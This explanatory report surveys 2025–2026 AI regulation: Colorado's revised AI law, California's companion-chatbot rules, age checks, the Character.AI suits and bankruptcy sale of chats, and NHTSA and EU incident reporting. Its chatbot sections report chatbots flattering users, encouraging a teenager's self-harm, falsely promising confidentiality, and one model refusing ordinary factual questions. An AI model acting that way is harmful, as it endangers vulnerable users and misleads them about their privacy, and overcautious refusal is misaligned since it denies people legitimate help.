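In 2024 Colorado passed what supporters called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments. People harmed by a system's decision were to get the reasons for it, a chance to correct their data and, where technically feasible, a human review.

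Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming that the law violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case as part of a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. Companies must instead give notice, explain adverse decisions within 30 days, keep records for three years, and offer correction and human reconsideration. The 2024 law already contained versions of the individual rights, so the legislature mostly removed the duties that companies would have owed to everyone and kept those that a person has to invoke.

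Supporters say Colorado's new AI law is better targeted than the old one, not a retreat from regulation. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the law now focuses on the outcomes of AI systems instead of the technology. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* makes a more concrete case. The new law removes exemptions for banks and credit unions, covers tools with too little influence over a decision to fall under the old one, and voids contracts that shift liability for discrimination between developer and deployer. Goodwin expects companies to keep testing their systems so they can prove they were careful if sued.

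The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, disagrees. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the safety and testing duties that the new law dropped, and points out that many industries are exempt and that individuals can't sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

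Each side is right about exemptions in different industries. The law now covers the cleaner's bank, but many insurers and health care organisations are largely exempt because other rules apply to them. EPIC has the better argument on testing, because Goodwin's incentive works only if companies expect discrimination claims, and a rejected applicant who sees only her own result seldom has grounds to bring one.

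The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His department published a draft on 11 August and a revision on 6 October, held a hearing on 26 October, and had apparently not issued a final version by early December. Much of the argument is about when software "materially influences" a decision. The October draft presumes that it does if the decision-maker looked at the output and the decision matched it. The company can rebut this by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

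In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, but the company, unlike the applicant, knows how its reviewer worked, so it is reasonable to ask the company for the evidence. The presumption is also the most direct response in any of these laws to the problem of reviewers approving a tool's output without scrutiny.

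Crenshaw also wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general has made only a non-binding promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC, by contrast, told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

The xAI lawsuit could still cause delay. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that it was continuing in October. However, the suit challenged the 2024 law, and EPIC noted in May that the repeal had removed many of the disputed provisions and might leave the court with little or nothing to decide.

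### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies have reason to resist detailed explanations because competitors could copy their models and customers could use the details to cheat. Crenshaw argues that people could use disclosed scores to work out a model's logic, and proposes that companies disclose the categories of data behind a score but not the score itself.

The cleaner's lender would indeed be easy to copy. Its model has three unknown numbers (the starting score and the two deductions), so a rival could calculate them from the scores of three suitably different customers. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs might require many thousands of scores. A rival might collect that many, but the cleaner has only her own. The risk is a good reason to stop anyone from requesting scores in bulk but a poor reason to withhold hers, because she would have to guess again if she had only the categories.

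Colorado's statute lets a deployer withhold trade secrets if it tells the consumer that it has done so, but the consumer has no way to judge the claim. Under the Court of Justice's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet, a company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides what the person may see. This is slower than letting the company decide.

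An explanation is more likely to invite cheating when the input is easy to fake. If the cleaner learns that a year with one employer helps, she can stay in her job, which the lender presumably wants, or lie about her start date, which a payslip would expose. Explanations are easier to exploit in fraud detection, where a thief who learns that payments above $900 trigger a check can steal $899 instead. Colorado therefore excludes many fraud prevention activities from its law. As a result, honest people whom such a system wrongly suspects may get no explanation, though they may need one most. Michigan's fraud detection system, MiDAS, produced tens of thousands of false accusations.

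### Faults that nobody reports

All four protections start with one person's file. Suppose the credit agency's software has mixed up the records of people with similar names, and lenders have wrongly refused 10,000 of them. If half read the notice carefully, a fifth of those dispute the entry and three quarters of the disputes succeed, the agency corrects 750 files. The other 9,250 people still can't get a loan. These rates are invented, but Robodebt followed a similar pattern, in which tribunals repeatedly cancelled individual debts while the government kept using the formula.

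Colorado's statute does not require a company that finds such an error in one file to look for it in others. Discrimination is even harder to catch this way. If a lender's model disadvantages women by penalising short employment, every woman it refuses may still receive an accurate explanation based on correct data. An impact assessment like those the 2024 law required could have revealed the disparity.

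Individual complaints can still expose a general fault if somebody counts them. Under Colorado's August draft, a company would have to keep a written justification for every human review. If 40 reviewers in a month reversed refusals because of mixed-up records, the attorney general could see the pattern and demand that the company reopen the other refusals. But he would first have to ask for the files. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the work would need four tenths of one employee.

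A rule could instead require the company to look for other people whenever a correction or appeal revealed an underlying problem likely to affect them. The company would have to reconsider their cases and report the number to the regulator. The cleaner's complaint about a stranger's missed payment would then also help people who had never opened the letter.

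## What should a chatbot for the general public be required to do?

A public chatbot rarely makes decisions about its users, so they usually have nothing to appeal. Any harm comes from the conversation itself. When a teenager tells a chatbot that he wants to die, its immediate reply matters most. Legislators have therefore required chatbots to protect users during the conversation, such as by telling them that they are talking to software and giving them the number of a crisis line.

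### What is measured and what is alleged

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, and the same rate would give 1.8 million today. The company also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's own estimates give an idea of how many people need a good reply, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal.

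Some families have sued chatbot companies over harm they blame on the chatbots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a proposed law, retells a newspaper's account of J.F., a 17-year-old with autism who began cutting himself, lost 20 pounds and withdrew from his family within six months. His mother found screenshots on his phone in which one chatbot on the companion app Character.AI brought up cutting as a way to cope with sadness, and another suggested that murder could be an acceptable response to his parents' rules. The screenshots are strong evidence of what the chatbots wrote but weaker evidence of why J.F. became ill, because a boy who was already getting worse might have turned to chatbots more.

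Cause and effect are also hard to separate in research on emotional dependence. In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks and found that heavier users of ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

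*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they trusted that model more. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings therefore has a commercial reason to leave the flattery in. The more serious claim, that flattery can feed a delusion over weeks of conversation, still rests mostly on individual cases. Forty-two attorneys general urged more than a dozen companies in December 2025 to guard against flattery and delusional output, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

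Some of the best evidence on sexual content comes from a company's own files. Internal rules at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to a Reuters investigation cited by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The rules don't show how often such conversations happened. Attorneys general also allege that Character.AI's chatbots drew children into explicit sexual conversations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), but no court has ruled on that allegation.

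Chatbots can also pose as licensed professionals. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that a Character.AI "therapist" told two consumer groups testing it that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". A chatbot has no control over what the company does with the chat, and no licence that it could lose for breaking confidentiality, as a human therapist could.

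### California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company markets it, so it probably covers ChatGPT as well as romance apps. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, simple voice assistants, and video game characters that can't discuss subjects such as self-harm. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that a business assistant might still qualify if customers could also use it for companionship.

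| Duty on the operator | Users covered | What the operator must publish or report |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is not human | Anyone whom it could reasonably mislead, and all known minors | Nothing |
| Maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services | Everyone | The protocol; from July 2027, a yearly count of referrals |
| Remind users at least every three hours to take a break | Known minors | Nothing |
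| Take reasonable measures against certain sexual content | Known minors | Nothing |

Telling users that a chatbot is software prevents deception, which is useful when a character claims to be a person. It probably does little to prevent attachment, because people who spend their evenings with a chatbot boyfriend generally know that he is software.

The crisis protocol is more substantial. In a typical design, software scans each message for signs of suicidal thinking. If it finds any, the chatbot stops any role-play and displays a hotline number. Among a million weekly users, OpenAI's rate of 0.15% would mean 1,500 people at risk. A scanner that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 1,350 correct alerts and nearly 10,000 false ones. That is far too many false alerts to justify sending police to people's homes, but it is acceptable if an alert only displays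 a phone number, which is a minor inconvenience to users who don't need it.

From July 2027, operators must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made, and the office will post the data. The count will depend on how many users are in danger, how many of them the scanner misses, and how many other users it flags by mistake. It would be much more useful alongside an estimate of how many people the scanner missed.

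The statute does little to limit designs that prolong use. According to a 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the bill required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging more use. Trade groups opposed the bill, and the final law kept only the three-hour reminder, and only for minors. Character.AI's users spend an average of two hours a day on the platform, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). Someone who chats for two hours every day may never see the reminder.

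The sexual content rule is also narrow. It covers explicit images and direct statements that the minor should engage in explicit conduct, so a long written role-play might fall outside it. SB 300, which the committee considered in January 2026, would replace "reasonable measures" with a duty to prevent such material and would no longer limit the material to images. TechNet and other industry groups objected that nobody had yet seen how the original law worked. They have a point about the wording, because a language model's replies vary and no operator can guarantee that a forbidden one will never appear. But a "reasonable measures" standard leaves a court to decide what was reasonable after a child has seen the material. A maximum failure rate under an agreed test would be stricter than "reasonable measures" and more achievable than a duty to prevent.

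Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The statute does not assign any agency to enforce it. A family can plausibly show injury if a chatbot encouraged self-harm, but would struggle to show that a missing break reminder injured anyone.

### How to test the replies

SB 243 does not require anyone outside the company to test the protocol, although researchers have shown how to do it. In 2025 Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide and had 13 clinical experts rate how dangerous a direct answer to each would be. They then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude answered all the very-low-risk questions directly and none of the very-high-risk ones, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between the levels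 in the middle. Gemini was much less likely to answer, and often declined to give even basic statistics.

Gemini's result suggests that tests should also penalise excessive caution. A chatbot that replies to everything with a hotline number would never give a dangerous answer, but it would be useless to a nurse with a factual question and might drive away someone who wanted to talk. All three companies have since replaced the models in the study, so its results no longer describe the models people use.

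Single questions are also easier for chatbots to handle safely than long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, the kind that dependent users have. In October it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. But it also evaluated its own model against a standard it wrote itself.

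An independent test before release would need clinicians to script long conversations with simulated users, some of them teenagers, and run each script many times. If a chatbot passes 100 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard rule that divides three by the number of clean runs. Among 1.2 million people at risk each week, a 3% failure rate would mean 36,000 bad replies. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. That is easy with software if another program can do most of the marking and clinicians check a sample.

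The main drawback of such a test is delay. Companies change their models often, and a test that took three months could keep a safer version from users who need it. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the pass mark in advance and using an automated version of the test to clear routine updates in a day. It could also keep some scripts secret so that companies couldn't train on them.

### The arithmetic of age checks

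Several of SB 243's duties apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives operators a reason not to find out. Another California law, due to apply from January 2027, reduces that incentive by requiring app developers to request an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age range even if it ignores the signal. However, the signal is only as accurate as the age someone entered when setting up the phone.

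Operators can also estimate age from a person's writing or face, but every such method makes mistakes. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10% of them minors, and its age check is right 90% of the time for both minors and adults. The check correctly identifies 9 million of the 10 million minors and misses the other 1 million. It also wrongly restricts 9 million of the 90 million adults, so half of the 18 million people it treats as minors are adults.

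| Accuracy for each group | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of those restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 50% |
| 95% | 500,000 | 4,500,000 | 32% |
| 99% | 100,000 | 900,000 | 8% |

An operator can catch more minors by treating every user whose age is in doubt as a minor. On a service with 10 million minors and 90 million adults, if this approach caught 98% of minors but wrongly restricted a quarter of adults, it would miss 200,000 minors and restrict 22.5 million adults.

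The restricted adults then have to prove their age, usually with an identity document or a face scan. Many people tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, and a passport photo on file makes those conversations much easier to trace to them. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed a contractor's files and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of them submitted to appeal an age decision. A service can limit the damage by having a separate company check the document, report only that the user is over 18, and delete the image.

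Age checks also raise a free-speech objection, because adults in the United States have a right to read and speak anonymously. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. But that case concerned material that states may keep from minors. A general chatbot also answers questions about algebra, religion and contraception, and minors are entitled to read about much of this. A law that made everyone show identification before asking such questions would be much harder to defend.

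In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter California bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. He called such interactions "abhorrent" but feared that the bill might end up banning minors from using these products altogether, when they need to learn to use AI safely.

Checking age only for the riskiest features would ease most of these problems. If a tenth of adults wanted erotic role-play and only they faced the 90% check, it would wrongly restrict 900,000 adults instead of 9 million. Crisis protocols can protect everyone without an age check, since suicidal adults need help too.

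### New York and other states

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, before California's. Like California's, it requires a crisis protocol, but operators must remind adults as well as minors that the chatbot is not human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A missing reminder is easier to act on in New York than in California because nobody has to prove an injury.

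A second New York law, aimed at unsafe chatbot features for children, takes effect in June 2027. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws in November 2026 and was still hiring for it. Colorado's attorney general is drafting rules for conversational AI services and for automated decisions.

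Some states regulate professional advice separately. Since August 2025, Illinois has banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. California's AB 489 forbids AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence. A ban on using a professional title is easier to enforce than a ban on giving the advice, because an investigator can search for characters called "therapist", while a chatbot may start treating depression without using the word. SB 243 doesn't address legal advice.

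### The rise and failure of Character.AI

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, and investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Its users invent characters and chat with them or share them. By October 2026 it had 12 million monthly users worldwide.

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, closely links his breakdown before his death to his romantic and sexual involvement with a Character.AI character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had died in 2023, sued in September 2025. Smalley reports that at least seven families have sued Character.AI over suicides or other mental harm. The company settled several of the cases in 2026, so no jury decided whether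 its chatbots had caused the deaths. In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot. Its Attorney General alleged that the platform lacked parental controls, adequate filters and effective age checks.

The company had already made its biggest change on 29 October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November and introduce age checks. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, said he had not seen a company take responsibility this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Meetali Jain, another of the families' lawyers, told Fortune (2025) that it was a "good first step" but that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy. She also worried about teenagers who had become dependent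 on a character and would suddenly lose it.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is poor evidence that child safety rules bankrupt chatbot companies. The company filed on 12 October 2026, under a procedure that let it keep operating while it looked for a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but its finances suggest that operations were the larger problem. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's report on the chief executive's court declaration. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company itself described the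 business as unsustainable even without its legal costs.

### Who gets the chats?

The company's most sensitive asset was its users' conversations. The data a buyer might acquire covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, and included internet addresses and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. The chatbot told people who asked that it was a "safe, confidential space", but the privacy policy allowed the company to transfer personal data if the company was sold. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had revised it on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer.

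In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of Character.AI and its data. The standard sale contract that the company filed on 5 November contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). But the court appointed an independent privacy expert to review the sale, Oregon's justice department announced (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*).

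On 14 November, Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated the day before. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bidder offered $10 million in cash and that the proposed agreement placed no limits on how it could use or resell the data. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) adds that the buyer would not even have had to honour users' requests to delete their data. Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. The judge let the bid open the auction, but only after Character.AI agreed to name the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

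Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business with a bid worth more than $32 million, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will separately pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. Adults' chats will move to the new owner so that the service can continue, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. As of 5 December 2026, neither sale is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete both sales around the end of the month.

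The exclusion gives the states much of what they wanted for children, but it depends on the company knowing which users are children. If a 15-year-old claimed to be 19 and the age check missed it, the buyer will get her chats along with those of adults. The buyer may also get the chats of someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18, although the states argued that chats written by minors should stay protected. Excluding the other children's data from the sale also doesn't delete it.

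Some safeguards survive a change of owner better than others. SB 243 binds whoever operates the platform, so Smirks and Pangs would need a crisis protocol from its first day. A promise of privacy is weaker, because a bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors and its users' private information may be one of the few things it can sell. Injured users who sue during the bankruptcy usually have to join the other creditors and may recover little. The company planned to close the platform if it found no buyer, which would have cut off millions of users at once. SB 243 has no rule for a shutdown, though a law could reasonably require operators to give notice, let people save their conversations and keep crisis referrals running until the last day.

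Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in before a company sells their data to a new owner. A stricter rule would make operators delete chats after a few months unless the user chose to keep them, which would leave fewer chats to sell. But the families' lawsuits relied on old chats, and automatic deletion could destroy the evidence of what a chatbot told a child. The law could let users, or the parents of a child who has died, get a full copy before the chats are deleted. It could also make the company keep any conversation in which its scanner had detected a risk of suicide, in a sealed archive that no buyer could open.

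## How do regulators find out that a deployed system is causing harm?

J.F.'s mother learned what chatbots had written to her son from screenshots on his phone. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool has no such evidence to show a regulator. Some regulators therefore require companies to report harm, while others depend on records, researchers and whistleblowers.

### Why complaints miss so much

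People can complain only if they suspect that a system contributed to what went wrong, and many never learn that a company used one. Even when they do, unfair treatment in hiring or benefits can be hard to assess because, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. New York City received two complaints about hiring tools in the first two years of enforcing Local Law 144.

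Even a well-informed applicant can't detect a small disadvantage. Suppose a hiring tool invites 10% of men to an interview but only 9% of equally qualified women, and 20,000 of each apply to the employers that use it. The tool invites 2,000 men and 1,800 women, so 200 women miss an interview they would have had if it invited women at the same rate as men. The other 18,000 women it rejects would have been rejected anyway. A rejected woman therefore has about a 1 in 91 chance of being one of the 200, and neither she nor her lawyer can tell whether she is.

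A single employer with 200 applicants of each sex would invite about 20 men and 18 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only someone who can see all 40,000 applications together would notice the gap.

### The crash-reporting order

Road crashes are easier to notice than biased rejections, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't rely on complaints to learn about them. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving under set conditions. Level 2 systems steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged.

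The order binds only the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named, not individual drivers. NHTSA's May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, gives their number as 106. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

| What happened | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
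|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing, but none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Lesser property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

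The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. NHTSA's older early-warning rules were much weaker. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, manufacturers had to report deaths and injuries only after a third party had claimed that a defect was involved. The reports came quarterly and did not identify which vehicles had these systems, so they had much the same limitation as complaints.

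NHTSA says the driver-assistance reports have informed many investigations. A case from 2026 shows the kind of pattern that crash data can reveal. In May the agency began investigating the self-driving company Avride after identifying 16 crashes in Texas in which its cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow ones or hit objects in the road. Only one crash injured anyone, and only slightly, so a regulator that waited for injury claims would have had at most one case to examine. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

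The second case was far more serious. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reported in September that the agency was investigating a driver-assistance system after five crashes into stopped vehicles, which killed three people and injured eleven. Five is a small number of crashes, but a repeated failure is good reason to investigate. NHTSA also reads police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, so the order may not have been solely responsible for either investigation.

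### What changed in 2025

NHTSA loosened the order in an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies previously had one day to report a death, a hospital trip or a crash involving a vulnerable road user, and now have five. They had objected that the one-day deadline kept staff on call at weekends and made errors more likely. NHTSA agreed, noting that its own follow-up often began several days later and that most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash. If so, the extra four days probably do little harm.

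Two other changes could further reduce the information the agency receives. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle had to be towed. They also no longer file a monthly statement when they have nothing to report, so the agency can't immediately distinguish a company with no crashes from one that has stopped reporting. The agency can still compare the reports with police records and news coverage. New York's hiring regulator had no such check when it reviewed only employers that had published an audit.

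The order also doesn't cover harm that involves no collision. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies to address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance without causing a collision, the order requires no report, even if the delay harms the patient. NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

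In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the order unchanged and asked the White House budget office, which must clear federal demands for information, to approve it for three more years. The agency also plans to turn the order into a regulation.

### Why a count needs a denominator

Suppose one robotaxi company reports 60 crashes in a year over 30 million miles, and another reports 12 over 2 million miles. The first company reports five times as many crashes, but the second has three times the crash rate, at 6 per million miles compared with 2. If the first company then expands to 90 million miles and reports 120 crashes, its count doubles while its rate falls by a third.

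NHTSA doesn't routinely collect mileage under the order, though it can request it during an investigation. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a scorecard for "apples-to-apples" comparison. The data is useful for finding defects, because investigators can recognise a repeated failure without knowing how far the cars have driven, but it doesn't help a city decide which company to allow on its streets. When Avride was investigated, it said its incidents had steadily declined relative to mileage, which nobody could check from the order's data alone.

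NHTSA expects about 5,425 reported crashes a year involving automated driving and 3,704 involving driver assistance. The difference doesn't show that automated driving is more dangerous, because companies must report many minor crashes for automated driving that they don't have to report for driver assistance, and the two technologies cover different distances on different roads. Even a rate per mile would mislead if one company drove mainly on motorways and another in crowded city centres.

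Chatbot use can be measured in hours or conversations, as driving is measured in miles. Regulators will learn little about a chatbot's safety from California's yearly count of crisis referrals, due from July 2027, unless operators also disclose how much people use the chatbot.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU has extended mandatory reporting beyond cars. Article 73 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report any "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products. Digital Policy Alert lists four kinds of incident: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

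The EU's AI Act normally requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several EU countries. The developer must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. These rules appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

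Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect yet. The EU's July amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a developer can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

The act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool that a private employer buys in November 2027 might therefore never come under the reporting duty in Article 73. Ordinary chatbots are usually not high-risk, so the duty usually doesn't cover them, though developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report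 serious incidents.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early-warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. It could work well when a medical device injures a patient, because a doctor will see the injury. Discrimination is harder to notice. The hiring tool that denied 200 women an interview produced no event for anyone to report, and a developer that never compares men's and women's results may never learn of an infringement.

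Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring developers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these monitoring plans, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). If the template required developers to compare how their systems perform between groups, they would find many of the infringements that Article 73 obliges them to report.

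### Incidents in the news

Voluntary records cover all kinds of AI, including systems that no reporting law applies to. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, takes submissions from the public, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find incidents in news coverage. The European Commission wants Article 73 reporting to align with the OECD's work, which would make it easier to combine official and voluntary records.

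Stanford University's AI Index, using the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Part of that increase may reflect wider use of AI or greater interest among journalists, so it doesn't show that AI became 56% more harmful. In the United States alone, NHTSA expects about 9,100 crash reports a year involving just two vehicle technologies. The definitions differ, and many of those crashes are minor, but the contrast suggests that a database based mainly on news reports can miss many incidents.

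News coverage also favours the unusual. A chatbot that insults a customer makes a better story than a tool that lowers 20,000 women's chances by one percentage point. The databases may also record a large failure as a single incident, so Robodebt, with 400,000 victims, could count the same as the insulted customer. The databases are useful for learning how systems fail, but they are poor evidence of how often failures happen.

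### Logs, researchers and whistleblowers

Logs can expose harm that nobody has noticed, provided they record the right things. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically from the same postponed dates, and developers and deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A regulator that received one complaint about a hiring tool could use the logs to examine thousands of other decisions. Six months is short for that purpose, because an applicant might need that long just to find out that a tool had rejected her. Colorado's new law requires companies to keep records for three years.

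European authorities will also have full access to a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to build and test it. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Trying other checks first is sensible, because code alone rarely shows how a system treats people. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some systems directly, can also order a company to preserve evidence.

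Independent researchers have less access. They can send invented résumés to a language model, but they can't see what an employer's tool did to real applicants. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The AI Act gives them no similar right to a hiring tool's results. NHTSA removes personal details and claimed business secrets from its crash reports and publishes them every month, which lets outsiders look for patterns the agency has overlooked.

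Whistleblowers can reveal what a company already knows, such as a failed bias test it decided not to publish. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. These protections forbid retaliation, but an engineer who speaks up may still struggle to find another job in the industry. American road safety law also offers whistleblowers money. In 2021 NHTSA awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai employee whose information about engine defects had led to penalties. That case did not involve AI, but a similar reward could persuade someone to report a hiring tool that discriminates in ways its victims could not detect.

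### What companies object to

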